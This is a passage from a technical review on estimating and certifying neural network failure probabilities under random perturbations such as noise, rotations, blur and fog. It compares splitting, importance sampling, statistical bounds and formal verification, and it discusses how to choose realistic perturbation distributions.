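At 70 million runs per image, a test set of 10,000 images would take 7 × 10^11 runs. Testing only whether the failure probability is above a critical value p_c takes fewer runs. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) does this with the Last Particle algorithm, a variant of adaptive splitting. At each step, the algorithm discards only the sample with the lowest score and replaces it with a copy of another sample, changed by t random moves.

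With N samples, each step lowers the natural logarithm of the probability of reaching the current level by 1/N on average. If the failure probability is p, reaching a failure therefore takes about N ln(1/p) steps. In the ideal case, the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with this mean. A tester can therefore choose a step limit that a network with failure probability above p_c is very unlikely to reach without a failure.

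With two samples and a 1% risk of wrongly passing such a network, the limit is 64 steps for p_c = 10^−10 and 167 steps for p_c = 10^−30. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/p_c, whereas the number of samples needed for plain sampling grows in proportion to 1/p_c. A pass, which Tit and colleagues call a certification, is a statistical result and does not prove that failures are absent.

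They tested two ImageNet networks on 100 correctly classified images each, with uniform noise, two samples, 20 moves per step and p_c = 10^−15:

| Network | Noise limit | Average network runs per image | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 1,388 | 71% |
| MobileNet | 0.03 | 1,274 | 64% |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 1,037 | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 1,537 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 1,434 | 71% |
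| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 1,160 | 59% |

The averages fall as the noise grows because the test stops when it finds a failure, and with more noise it finds failures for more images and after fewer steps. An image took between 15 and 34 seconds on one graphics processor. This is slow for so few runs, because each move can't start until the one before it finishes. Testers can save some time by processing several images in parallel.

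Tit and colleagues also compared the test with exact verification on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They checked five properties of each network, for a total of 225 cases. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe, and reached a decision on six that the verifier could not settle. It also passed nine cases that the verifier had rejected, even with p_c = 10^−50. Tit and colleagues attribute these nine passes to violations rarer than p_c, but the test could also have passed these cases because its random moves failed to reach the violations.

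They estimate that their method, with two samples and 50 moves instead of 1,000 of each, needs about 10,000 times fewer runs than the method of Webb and colleagues. But two samples are enough only for a yes-or-no test. Last Particle can also estimate p. With N samples, the estimate after k steps without a failure is (1 − 1/N)^k, and its relative error in the ideal case is √(p^(−1/N) − 1). With two samples and p = 10^−12, the relative error is 100,000%, and a typical estimate is near 3 × 10^−17.

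Reaching a relative error of 10% at p = 10^−12 takes about 2,800 samples and 77,000 steps. With 50 moves per step, that is nearly four million runs, about 30 times fewer than splitting with 1,000 moves. Most of the saving comes from using fewer moves, and it holds only if 50 moves are enough.

A test of this kind has two settings, the critical probability and the permitted risk of a wrong pass. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that measures of probabilistic robustness already need a tolerance for failures, and that testing them on a finite sample adds a second number, which makes the result harder to interpret. Their alternative, tower robustness, also uses hypothesis testing. The two settings have different purposes, however. The critical probability sets how much failure is acceptable, and the permitted risk limits how often the test may be wrong, which any test based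 on random draws has to allow for.

### Moves that follow the gradient

Random moves are inefficient in images with thousands of values, because most small changes barely affect the score. The gradient shows which changes raise it, and Webb and colleagues and the Last Particle paper both suggested using it. But gradient-based moves need a target distribution that changes smoothly, and splitting uses sharp levels that a sample either reaches or doesn't.

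The 2023 estimator by Tit and colleagues replaces the sharp levels with gradual weights. A failing perturbation has weight 1, and any other perturbation has a negative score s and weight e^(βs). With β = 1, a score of −1 gives a weight of 0.37 and a score of −3 gives 0.05. At β = 0, every perturbation has weight 1. As β grows, the weights of non-failing perturbations shrink toward 0, so the average weight falls toward the failure probability p. The algorithm raises β in steps, estimates the ratio by which the average weight falls at each step, and multiplies these ratios to estimate p.

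Between steps, it copies and discards samples according to their weights and then moves them. One version uses Langevin moves, which combine a step along the gradient with random noise. The other uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves each sample for several steps like a ball rolling over a landscape. Both then accept or reject the new position using a rule like that of Metropolis–Hastings.

The researchers also ran the same algorithm with random moves to measure the benefit of the gradient, and compared all three with the splitting method of Webb and colleagues. They counted each gradient as two network runs. On a flat boundary with a known failure probability of 10^−12, the gradient methods were clearly more accurate for the same number of runs. At 10^−6, the advantage was smaller and disappeared when the number of runs was high.

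For one MNIST image, a very long run of the Hamiltonian version estimated the failure probability at 2.7 × 10^−16. Splitting needed at least 500 moves per level to match that estimate on average, and gave lower estimates with fewer moves. The Hamiltonian version needed about ten moves per step. Each run in this comparison evaluated the network between roughly 20,000 and four million times.

The gradient estimates also varied much less than the splitting estimates, but splitting was at a disadvantage in that part of the comparison. Its runs with 200 or more moves used only 8 or 16 samples. Keeping 10% of those leaves one or two survivors at most, so large variation was almost inevitable.

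Two ImageNet examples used up to about 400,000 network runs per estimate. The reference failure probabilities were 3.2 × 10^−11 for an image tested on a MobileNetV2 and 1.1 × 10^−8 for one tested on a ResNet-18. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10^12 and 9 × 10^9 runs, respectively, to reach 10% precision. Random moves gave lower or more variable estimates, and splitting returned zero for the ResNet-18 image. No independent method confirmed the reference values, though on MNIST splitting had converged to the same result when it had enough moves.

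The Langevin moves are a simpler special case of the Hamiltonian ones, but they did slightly better on MNIST. Tit and colleagues suspect that their automatic tuning of the Hamiltonian version was far from optimal. Both versions require a network with usable gradients, and one setting needs tuning for each type of network. Unlike the Last Particle test, neither version has a guarantee for a finite number of samples.

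### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws perturbations from a new distribution under which failures are common. To correct for the change, it gives each failing draw a weight equal to its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. Draws that don't fail get a weight of zero. The average weight over all draws is an unbiased estimate of p.

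The flat boundary from the discussion of Gaussian noise shows how effective this can be. If the boundary is 4.75 standard deviations from the image, p is one in a million. If we shift the centre of the noise to the nearest point on the boundary, half of the draws fail, each with a weight of at most about 1.2 × 10^−5. About 540 draws are then enough for a relative error of 10%. This number doesn't depend on how many pixel values the image has, because the weight depends only on the component of the noise towards the boundary.

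These are the network runs needed for a relative error of 10% under ideal conditions, calculated from the formulas above:

| Method | p = 10^−6 | p = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10^8 | 10^14 |
| Splitting, ρ = 0.1, 1,000 moves | 3 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^8 |
| Last Particle, 50 moves | 10^6 | 4 × 10^6 |
| Importance sampling, flat boundary in a known position | 540 | 810 |

The last row leaves out the computation needed to find the boundary, and small mistakes in the new distribution can greatly increase the number of draws needed. Suppose the new distribution also makes the noise 5% stronger in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The average squared weight is then about 600,000 times the square of the average weight, so the sample is only about as informative as one 600,000 times smaller. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling is known to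 scale poorly with the number of inputs.

A worst-case search can help find where to sample. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to locate vulnerable regions and then directs the sampling there. It reports accurate estimates for several networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledges that the method depends on how well the attack works and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

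The first-order reliability method, one of the classical methods in the comparison, comes from structural engineering. It finds the nearest failure and treats the boundary there as flat. For Gaussian noise, this gives the formula p = Φ(−d/s) again. Importance sampling also starts from the nearest failure, but it runs the network on every draw and so corrects for the actual shape of the boundary.

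A network may have several separate failure regions. If two flat boundaries lie on opposite sides of the image, each 4.75 standard deviations away, the failure probability is two in a million. Shifting the noise towards only one of them gives an estimate of about one in a million, because the chance that a draw lands beyond the other boundary is about 10^−21. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, since such a draw would have an enormous weight, but in practice one will never occur.

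Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by finding all the relevant regions before they sample. Their method first finds the failure with the highest probability density. It then excludes everything beyond a plane through that point and searches for the most likely failure in what remains, repeating this until no failures are left. The points found this way are called dominating points, and the method samples noise for the estimate from a mixture of distributions, one centred on each point. The search uses mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that can represent common networks because they are built from linear pieces.

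They tested it on data from a gamma-ray telescope, using ten measured features of each image as inputs instead of the pixels. A network with two hidden layers of 20 units had 217 dominating points for a single input, and 50,000 draws then gave precise estimates. Finding each point requires solving an optimisation problem that gets harder as the network grows, and a network for full images could have vastly more points.

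In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that finding only the most significant dominating points is often enough. If the second boundary in the example were six standard deviations away instead of 4.75, it would add only one in a billion to a failure probability of one in a million, so missing it would hardly matter. They warn that leaving points out risks underestimating the failure probability, and recommend including all of them where feasible.

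Another option is to learn the new distribution. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) does this with a neural network, in a framework called *Deep Importance Sampling*. When used to test autonomous vehicles, the framework needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. This factor is specific to that test, because the possible saving depends on how rare the failures are.

### Shifts, blur and weather

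The image experiments with splitting, Last Particle and the gradient-informed estimator all used pixel noise, but the methods are not limited to it. Splitting needs only a score, a way to draw a perturbation and a way to make small changes to it, and it can make those changes to the setting z instead of the pixels. The Last Particle paper shows how to convert standard Gaussian numbers into other distributions. For example, if g is a standard Gaussian number, the angle 30 × (2Φ(g) − 1) is uniform between −30 and 30 degrees, and a random change to g produces a random change in the angle.

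For shifts, rotations and blurs with a single strength parameter, plain sampling or a grid is often sufficient. A combined shift and rotation has three parameters, so a failure probability of one in a million corresponds to a box covering 1% of each parameter's range. For CIFAR-10, that is 0.6 degrees of rotation and 0.06 pixels of shift along each axis. Engstrom and colleagues used a much coarser grid and still found a failure of a standard network for most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, although a network could fail only in a region as small as this box.

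Fog and snow are better candidates for splitting because they have many random parameters, and failures on a well-trained network could be rare. Kang and colleagues used gradients to optimise the fog pattern, so gradient-informed moves should be possible for fog. But the score may be harder to follow than for pixel noise if it has many separate peaks, as the loss does for shifts and rotations. Splitting starts with thousands of samples spread over the whole set, so it can climb many peaks at once, but it will probably miss a tall, narrow peak if no early sample lands near it.

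## What a clean result proves

A test can end without showing a failure in four ways. A search can find no failing perturbation, a verifier can prove that none exists, every random draw can come out right, or an estimator such as splitting can return a tiny probability. These results support very different claims about an image:

| Result | What follows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A search finds no failure | The network is right at the settings tried | Failures at any other setting |
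| A verifier issues a certificate for the set S | w(x) = 0, and p(x) = 0 for every distribution on S | Failures outside S |
| n independent draws give no failure | p(x) is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | Failures rarer than that |
| Splitting or importance sampling returns a tiny estimate | p(x) is close to the estimate if the samples reached all the important failure regions | A much larger p(x), from a region the samples missed |

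### A search that finds nothing

Mu and Lim point out that a failing perturbation may exist even if an attack doesn't find one. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound.

Defences have often passed their designers' tests and then failed against new attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference, all designed to resist small pixel changes. Seven made the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the failures, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the designers had tried to test each one with attacks tailored to it. In *TSS* (2020), Li, Rimanic and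 colleagues describe the field as stuck in a cycle of new defences and attacks that break them. Adversarial training has held up better, including against AutoAttack in PRBench.

These were all defences against pixel noise, where gradient search works comparatively well. With rotations, gradient search often misses failures that ten random draws would find, so an unsuccessful search is even weaker evidence of robustness.

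### From a grid to a proof

A grid search can prove that there are no failures between its points if the tester knows how fast the output can change. The score function s from the splitting method is negative while the network is right. If grid angles are two degrees apart, every angle lies within one degree of a grid point. If s is −3 at that point and can rise by at most L per degree, there is no failure within one degree of it when L is below 3. If L is 12, the result at that point rules out failures only at angles less than a quarter of a degree away, so the grid points must be less than half a degree apart.

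A function with such a limit on its rate of change is called Lipschitz continuous, and L is a Lipschitz constant. The limit has to be proven, because the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points misses a narrow peak between them. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) applies this kind of search to the outputs of large ImageNet classifiers under combined rotation, shift and scaling. The result is a proof only if the limit used is a true upper bound.

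Proven limits for the output of a deep network are usually far too high to be useful, since every layer can amplify a change. DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the idea to the pixels instead. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, set out its steps for one pixel and one interval of angles:

1. Compute the pixel's value at several angles, and fit one straight line just below these values and another just above.
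2. Calculate a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
3. Check the gap at closely spaced angles, and move each line outwards far enough to cover anything that could happen between the checks.

In one of their MNIST tests, the gap can change by at most 29 per radian, or about half the brightness range per degree. With 247 checks in a one-degree interval, every angle is within 0.002 degrees of a check, so the lines need an extra margin of only 0.001.

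Every rotated version of the image within the interval lies between the lines. A verifier passes this region through the network and computes lower and upper limits on each label's score. If the right label's lower limit exceeds every other label's upper limit, the network classifies the image correctly at every rotation in the interval.

A failed check is inconclusive, because the region between the lines also contains pictures that are not rotations of the original, and the limits on the scores are loose. On one CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 10 degrees, FGV, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 23% of the images, while the method of Cohen and colleagues certified 65%. So at least 42% of the images had no failures, but FGV could not certify them.

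### How far certificates for rotations reach

The method of Cohen and colleagues, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's slow optimisation steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For the first 100 test images of each collection, it gave these results:

| Pictures | Rotations | Correct when unperturbed | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 s |
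| CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.9 s |
| TinyImageNet | up to 5° | 59% | 18% | 3.7 s |

DeepG certified the same shares on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but took 211 seconds per image on MNIST and 40 minutes on CIFAR-10. However, it ran on an older processor without a graphics card. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are small, with four and five layers, compared with 50 in a ResNet-50. The TinyImageNet result covers only a sixth of the range of angles that Engstrom and colleagues tested.

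The share of images certified also depends on how finely the tester divides the range. Super-DeepG certified 86% of the MNIST digits with six-degree intervals and 98% with one-degree intervals, which was every digit the network classified correctly to begin with.

Developers can train networks to be easier to certify. Earlier verifiers were too slow to run during training, so *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced FGV, which was between 60 and 42,600 times faster. The researchers also used FGV to verify a network for autonomous driving. Super-DeepG certified 63.1% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on a network trained this way, which classified 80.5% of the unperturbed images correctly. That certification rate is no better than the 65% in the table, and the difference is within the uncertainty of the table's 100-image sample.

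In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to camera movements. For an MNIST network, the certified share was 76% when the camera could turn sideways by up to one degree, 25% for up to five degrees, and zero for up to ten. They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. It was certified for 16% of the test images under camera shifts of up to 10 cm, but for only 1% under rotations of up to one degree.

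These shares may be low partly because the bounds are loose, so they don't mean that the runway classifier fails on 99% of images after a slight rotation. Dividing the range further could tighten the bounds. Training the classifier without a robustness objective may also have lowered the shares.

A certificate's coverage depends on how the perturbation is modeled. The camera certificates assume a flat scene, a known lens distortion and nothing blocking the view. A proof for all rotations and a separate proof for all shifts don't cover combinations of the two, and many of the MNIST digits that Engstrom and colleagues tested were misclassified only under a combination.

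### Certificates for blur

Li and colleagues use randomised smoothing to certify robustness to blur. Their smoothed classifier g runs the network f on copies of the image with random amounts of extra blur, rather than with pixel noise.

The proof uses the fact that two Gaussian blurs in succession equal one stronger blur. If the squared width of the blur measures its amount, the amounts simply add. Let the extra amount follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, and let p be the probability that f is wrong on the image with this extra blur. If the image already has a blur of amount α, the total is never below α, and at every amount above α its probability density is e^(α/μ) times what it was before. The probability that f is wrong can therefore rise to at most e^(α/μ) p. As long as this is below one half, g is right, so g has no failure for any blur up to

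α = μ ln(1/(2p)).

With p = 1%, that is 3.9 times the mean extra blur. An exponential distribution suits this purpose because blur can only be added, and Li and colleagues found that it gives better certificates than a Gaussian.

The certificate covers Gaussian blur but not motion blur or frosted glass. As with pixel noise, it applies to g rather than f, and holds only with a stated confidence.

Rotations don't combine as neatly, because each one interpolates the pixels, so two small rotations give a slightly different picture from one large one. TSS therefore computes the picture at many sampled angles and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much any rotation in between can differ from the nearest sampled one. It then covers that difference with a certificate against pixel noise. It certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Super-DeepG certifies f itself,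 but it has covered this range only for MNIST digits.

### No failures in n draws

If a network has failure probability p on an image, n independent draws all come out right with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 3/n this is about 5%. A tester who sees no failure can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n.

The exact constant is ln 20, or about 2.996. Showing that p is below one in a million takes three million draws without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion. At the DenseNet speed of five million draws an hour, the first test takes 36 minutes for a single image and the second takes 25 days.

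The bound holds for any network and any shape of failure region, provided the tester fixes the number of draws in advance and draws independently from the intended perturbation distribution. If the tester finds a failure and repairs the network, the old draws can't be used to bound the repaired network's failure probability, because the repair may have fitted the network to them.

The 5% risk applies to each image separately. If 1,000 images all have failure probabilities of exactly 3/n, about 50 will pass. For all 1,000 bounds to hold with 95% confidence, each has to be 9.9/n instead of 3/n.

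*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares ways to calculate such limits. The textbook interval, which uses a normal approximation, runs from zero to zero when there are no failures. If p is 1/n, this happens 37% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true value. The exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, is always valid, although somewhat wider than necessary. Its usual two-sided form gives an upper limit of 3.7/n for zero failures. Wilson's interval, a common alternative, gives 3.8/n, but it isn't valid in every case. The one-sided exact limit is 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

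### Sampling methods with a guarantee

Other methods also give guarantees from random draws without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Baluta and colleagues, in *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), test whether the failure probability is at most a threshold θ or above θ + η, with a chosen limit on the risk of a wrong answer. The gap η is necessary because no finite sample can separate a probability of exactly θ from one just above it. Narrower gaps require more draws, and telling one in a million from two in a million with a 5% risk of error either way takes roughly 16 million.

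PRoA (2022) is a similar test for perturbations such as rotations, but it can stop as soon as the result is clear. A tester can't do this with an ordinary 95% bound, because checking the bound after every draw and stopping the first time it is favourable raises the risk of a wrong pass above 5%. PRoA uses wider limits that remain valid however often the tester checks.

CC-Cert, by Pautov and colleagues (2022), uses Chernoff's inequality. Let Z be the amount by which a random perturbation changes the network's label probabilities, and let d be the smallest change that could alter the answer. For any positive t,

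p ≤ E[exp(t(Z − d))].

The inequality always holds, but the average on the right has to be estimated from draws, and rare large values can dominate it. Suppose d = 0.4, Z is 0.01 on almost every draw, and one draw in a million is a failure with Z = 0.9. With t = 50, a sample of 10,000 draws will almost certainly contain no failure and give an estimated bound of 3 × 10^−9, about 300 times below the true failure probability. The true average is about 72,000, which is a correct but useless bound on a probability. A guarantee based on sampling therefore also needs a condition on how much exp(tZ) varies.

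Sampling can also help a verifier. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) estimates the range of each neuron's input from random draws and uses this instead of the looser proven range. With at least 99% confidence, its method certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers could. The method relies on a result much like the 3/n bound, which limits, with a stated confidence, the share of new draws that fall outside the sampled range.

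They note that this leaves open how far outside the sampled range those draws may fall, so they add limits based on extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in the sample. With pixel noise, the largest possible value can be far above the largest sampled one. Suppose a neuron adds up 3,072 pixel values with equal weights, and uniform noise changes each value by at most ε. The largest change in 10,000 draws is typically about 120ε, while the largest possible change is 3,072ε. A result obtained from sampled ranges therefore applies to random noise and doesn't rule out an attack.

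*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) excludes probabilistic methods from its comparisons on the grounds that a guarantee that holds only with some probability is undesirable. This standard is reasonable if an attacker chooses the perturbation. For random perturbations, a 95% confidence bound on the failure probability p can be more useful than a verifier that returns no answer.

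### Extrapolating from a bell curve

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) needs only a few hundred draws per image because it assumes a shape for the distribution of the scores, which are the network's highest confidence in any wrong label on each draw. If a statistical test finds no clear departure from a normal distribution, *RoMA* fits one to the scores and calculates the probability of exceeding a threshold. Otherwise, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make them look more normal, and tests again. Without this step, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images passed.

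In their first example, the wrong confidence has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059 over 10,000 draws. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of 4%. About 400 of the draws would exceed the threshold, so the tester could count them instead of fitting a curve. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the threshold would be six standard deviations above the mean, but a few hundred draws rarely include a value more than three above it. The result would then depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve in a range where there are no data.

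Levy and Katz write that the method provides formal guarantees and that the statistical test ensures its soundness. But a test on a few hundred draws can't detect a rare second group of values. Suppose one draw in 10,000 lands in a separate failure region and the rest follow a perfect bell curve whose mean is six standard deviations below the threshold. A sample of 500 draws misses the failure region 95% of the time. RoMA would then report a failure probability of one in a billion, when the true figure is 100,000 times higher. With the same 500 draws, the 3/n bound would show only that p is below 0.6%.

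Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, also fit a normal distribution, but to the difference between the raw scores. They argue that when the noise is weak, this difference is roughly a sum of many small contributions from individual pixels, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. They acknowledge that the fit becomes doubtful for very small probabilities and correct it with splitting, so the corrected result is only as reliable as the splitting estimates.

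### How splitting can miss most of the failures

Splitting keeps the samples with the highest scores at each level, so it can abandon a failure region whose scores rise late. Karl Breitung published counterexamples of this kind in 2019, for the version of splitting that structural engineers call subset simulation. One of them has two settings, z₁ and z₂, which are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the sign convention used here, the score is the larger of

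s₁ = 0.1z₁ − 0.85 up to z₁ = 3.5, and z₁ − 4 beyond it
s₂ = z₂ − 2.3 up to z₂ = 2, and 0.1z₂ − 0.5 beyond it.

The score reaches zero at z₁ = 4 or z₂ = 5. The failure probability is therefore Φ(−4) + Φ(−5), or 3.2 × 10^−5, and 99% of it comes from z₁.

With 10% of the samples kept at each level, the first level is at a score of −0.685. About half of the samples above it have a high z₁ and half a high z₂. From there, s₂ rises quickly with z₂, while s₁ hardly rises until z₁ passes 3.5. The second level is at −0.267, which a sample can reach with z₂ above 2.33 or with z₁ above 3.73. Only about one sample in 1,000 at the first level has a z₁ that high, so a run with 1,000 independent samples has a 39% chance of containing none. With 300 samples, the number Webb and colleagues used on the DenseNet, the chance is 75%.

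After that, all the samples climb towards z₂ = 5. Small moves will rarely take one to the other region, because z₁ would have to rise above 3.7 with no increase in the score to guide it. The run ends with an estimate of about 2.9 × 10^−7, some 110 times too low. With 1,000 samples, the usual formula gives this estimate a relative error of 24%.

Repeating the run is not a dependable check. With 300 samples per level, five independent runs have a 24% chance of all missing the main region and agreeing with one another. Using 10,000 almost always avoids the problem here, but a tester who doesn't know the shape of the score can't tell how many samples are enough.

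Splitting can also go wrong if the moves are too few or too small. The samples then stay close to the few survivors they were copied from, and 10,000 samples may carry no more information than a few hundred independent ones. The error formula assumes independent samples, so it understates the error in this case. Doubling the number of moves and comparing the results exposes some of these cases, but it can't reveal a region that no sample came near.

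Splitting works no better than plain sampling when most samples have the same score, because the algorithm can't rank them. This happens when a network is so confident that the computer rounds its label probabilities to exactly 0 and 1. Computing the score from the network's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities, usually avoids this.

Importance sampling makes the same error if its search finds the boundary at five standard deviations but misses the one at four, and its measured variance will also be small. Bai and colleagues argue that less important regions can often be left out, but they assume that the search has found the most important one.

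### Upper bounds instead of estimates

Arief and colleagues, in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2021), avoid underestimating the failure probability by aiming for an upper bound. They assume that failures are monotone: if the network fails at some setting, it also fails whenever every parameter is at least as severe. Under this assumption, if the network is right at one setting, it is also right at all milder settings.

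For example, let blur and fog each have a strength that is uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the network is right at (0.9, 0.9), (1.0, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.0). The settings milder than at least one of these cover 0.81 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 95% of the square, so three runs of the network are enough to bound the failure probability at 5%. For problems with more parameters and rarer failures, Arief and colleagues fit a small neural network whose predicted failure region contains everything not yet proven safe. They then find all the dominating points of this larger region and estimate its probability by importance sampling. The estimate may be much too high, but if the assumption holds, only sampling error can make it too low.

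Monotone failure is plausible for the strength of a blur or the density of fog. It is false for rotations and shifts, where Engstrom and colleagues found ranges of failing angles with correct answers in between. Splitting is also most likely to miss failure regions of this kind. Suppose nearly all of a well-trained network's failures lie in a box covering 1% of the range of the angle and of each of the two shifts, so their probability is about one in a million. If the score begins to rise only within a box twice as wide in each parameter, a starting sample lands there with a probability of eight in a million. A splitting run with 10,000 samples then has a 92% chance of starting with none in the box. If the network also has an easily found failure region with a probability of one in a billion, the run will probably give that figure, which is 1,000 times too low.

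With so few parameters, a tester can combine certificates with plain sampling instead. Suppose a verifier divides the rotations between −30 and 30 degrees into 60 equal intervals and certifies 57 of them. If all angles are equally likely, the failure probability is at most 5%, because failures can only lie in the other three intervals. If 3,000 random angles from those three intervals produce no failures, the 95% confidence bound for the whole range is 5% × 3/3,000, or one in 20,000. Plain sampling over the full range would need 60,000 draws for the same bound.

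Combinations of shifts and rotations take longer to verify. For shifts of up to three pixels in either direction along each axis, in steps of 0.2 pixels, and the same 60 intervals of angle, the verifier must check 54,000 boxes per image. At the roughly 0.1 seconds per interval that Super-DeepG needed for CIFAR-10 rotations, this would take about an hour and a half. The actual time would be longer, because a box with three parameters takes longer to check than an interval with one.

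## Where the perturbation distribution comes from

More draws make a failure probability more precise, but they can't correct a perturbation distribution that differs from the conditions of use. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly as long as the camera tilts by no more than 25 degrees either way, and fails at every larger tilt. Its failure probability depends on how often large tilts occur:

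| Distribution of the tilt | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform, up to 30 degrees either way | 17% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 degrees | 1.2% |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 degrees | 6 in 10 million |

The network fails at the same tilts in every row. The worst-case result is also the same, as long as the perturbation set includes tilts above 25 degrees.

The probabilities of rare failures are the most sensitive to the details of the distribution. If the standard deviation is 5.5 degrees instead of 5, the failure probability is nearly ten times higher. An engineer needs about 200 independent measurements to estimate the standard deviation to within 10%, and even then the calculation assumes a normal distribution. If one camera in 1,000 has a loose mount that raises its standard deviation to 20 degrees, the overall failure probability is about 2 in 10,000, some 370 times the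 figure in the last row. A sample of 200 cameras has an 82% chance of containing no loose mount.

A uniform distribution is not a neutral choice either, because the failure probability depends on how the tester measures the perturbation. Suppose a network fails when the width of a blur exceeds 3 pixels. If the width is uniform between 0 and 4 pixels, the failure probability is 25%. If the squared width is uniform between 0 and 16, the range of blurs is the same but the failure probability is 44%.

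### The perturbation set is also a choice

Worst-case search doesn't require knowing how often each perturbation occurs, but someone still has to decide which perturbations to allow. The network in the example has no failures if the set ends at 20 degrees, but it fails if the set ends at 30. A bracket that stops the camera at 20 degrees would justify the smaller set. Without such a limit, a cautious tester may keep widening the set until it includes pictures that nobody could recognise.

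*Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025), a control theory paper, distinguishes disturbances the designer left out of the set from those given the wrong probabilities. Wrong probabilities don't affect a worst-case guarantee, but an omitted disturbance can invalidate it. The omission may have a much smaller effect on the failure probability. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees, extending the set from 20 to 30 degrees raises w(x) from 0 to 1, but p(x) only from zero to 6 in 10 million.

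### Uniform noise does not resemble a sensor

Most work on failure probability uses pixel noise of limited size. Of the 13 groups of estimators Zhao lists, ten use such noise, two use changes such as rotations, and one alters text.

A uniform draw from a norm ball almost always lands near the surface when the image has many values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the probability that a draw lands closer to the center than 99% of the radius is 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10^−14.

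The same is true when ε limits the largest change in any single value. Most values change by much less than ε, but at least one almost always comes within 1% of it. The total length of the noise is also nearly constant, at about 32ε with a standard deviation of 0.8%. A test with uniform noise "up to 8/255" therefore covers essentially one noise strength and almost never includes weaker noise.

Camera noise varies with the amount of light. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average typically varies by 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by 10, or 10%. Compression and other processing also make errors in neighbouring pixels depend on each other. A more realistic test first draws the lighting and exposure, then draws noise to match. If a network fails on 1% of draws at night and almost never by day, and a fifth of the images are taken at night, its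 failure probability is about 0.2%.

Mangal and colleagues expect the true distribution to be unknown in most cases. They suggest using a standard one, which they say still gives useful information about the network. A failure probability computed this way can help compare networks, but doesn't show how often a network will fail in use.

Wang and colleagues also consider it typically infeasible to model accurately the perturbations a network will encounter. They advise choosing a distribution that covers every perturbation of concern. Their CIFAR-10 results support this advice for training. Training on noise about three times too strong gave results about four percentage points worse than training on the right strength, while training on noise about three times too weak gave results fourteen points worse. But even with well-chosen training noise, the tester still doesn't know which test result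 applies in use. The network trained on weak noise, for example, has a mean failure probability of 7.6% under weak noise and 24% under strong noise.

### Logs, weather records and simulators

Engineers can measure sensor noise in a laboratory by photographing an evenly lit surface at different exposures. For tilt, vibration or dirt on the lens, they need records from cameras in use. If a tilt sensor recorded 30,000 trips and the camera never tilted beyond 25 degrees, the 3/n bound limits the probability of such a tilt to one in 10,000 per trip with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. The bound requires the trips to be independent. It can't be applied to individual video frames, because a camera knocked askew stays askew from one frame to the next.

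Weather records show how often fog occurs, but the tester has to convert the recorded fog into changes to an image. Meteorologists define visibility V roughly as the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. At distance d, the remaining share is 0.05^(d/V). If visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast. This conversion needs the distance to each object, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. The records must also match the conditions in which the system is used, since an airport's fog statistics overstate how often a vehicle drives in fog if it stays parked on foggy days.

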